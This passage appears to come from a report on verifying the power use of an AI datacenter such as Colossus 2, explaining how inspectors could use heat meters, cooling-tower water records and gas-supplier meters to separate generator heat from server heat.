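A combined-cycle plant releases less heat overall than simple gas turbines but can make water records more misleading. The plant has to condense its steam, often using a cooling tower. If 57 percent of the fuel's energy became electricity and 30 percent went to the tower, a 300 MW plant would reject about 160 MW of heat through the tower. A checker who had only the site's total water use could mistake that for the heat from 160 MW of servers. Simple gas turbines need much less water, mainly to cool the incoming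 air or to reduce emissions.

An inspector can exclude the generators' heat by drawing the boundary around the computer halls instead of the whole property. Heat meters on the halls' coolant loops don't register the turbine exhaust, and a separate meter can measure the water used by the power plant's cooling tower. The inspector then compares the heat from the halls with all the electricity entering them, from the grid and from the generators. At Colossus 2, most of the generators' heat is already released in Mississippi and the servers' heat in Tennessee, but an inspector would still need a meter on the cables that cross the state line.

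The gas supplier's meter provides another record that the operator doesn't control. If the inspector knew only that the turbines were 33 to 38 percent efficient, 1,030 MW of gas would imply 340 to 390 MW of electricity. The inspector would also have to check whether the supplier's energy figure includes the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed. Gas bills often include this heat, while turbine makers usually leave it out of their efficiency figures, and mixing the two conventions would change the estimate by about a tenth.
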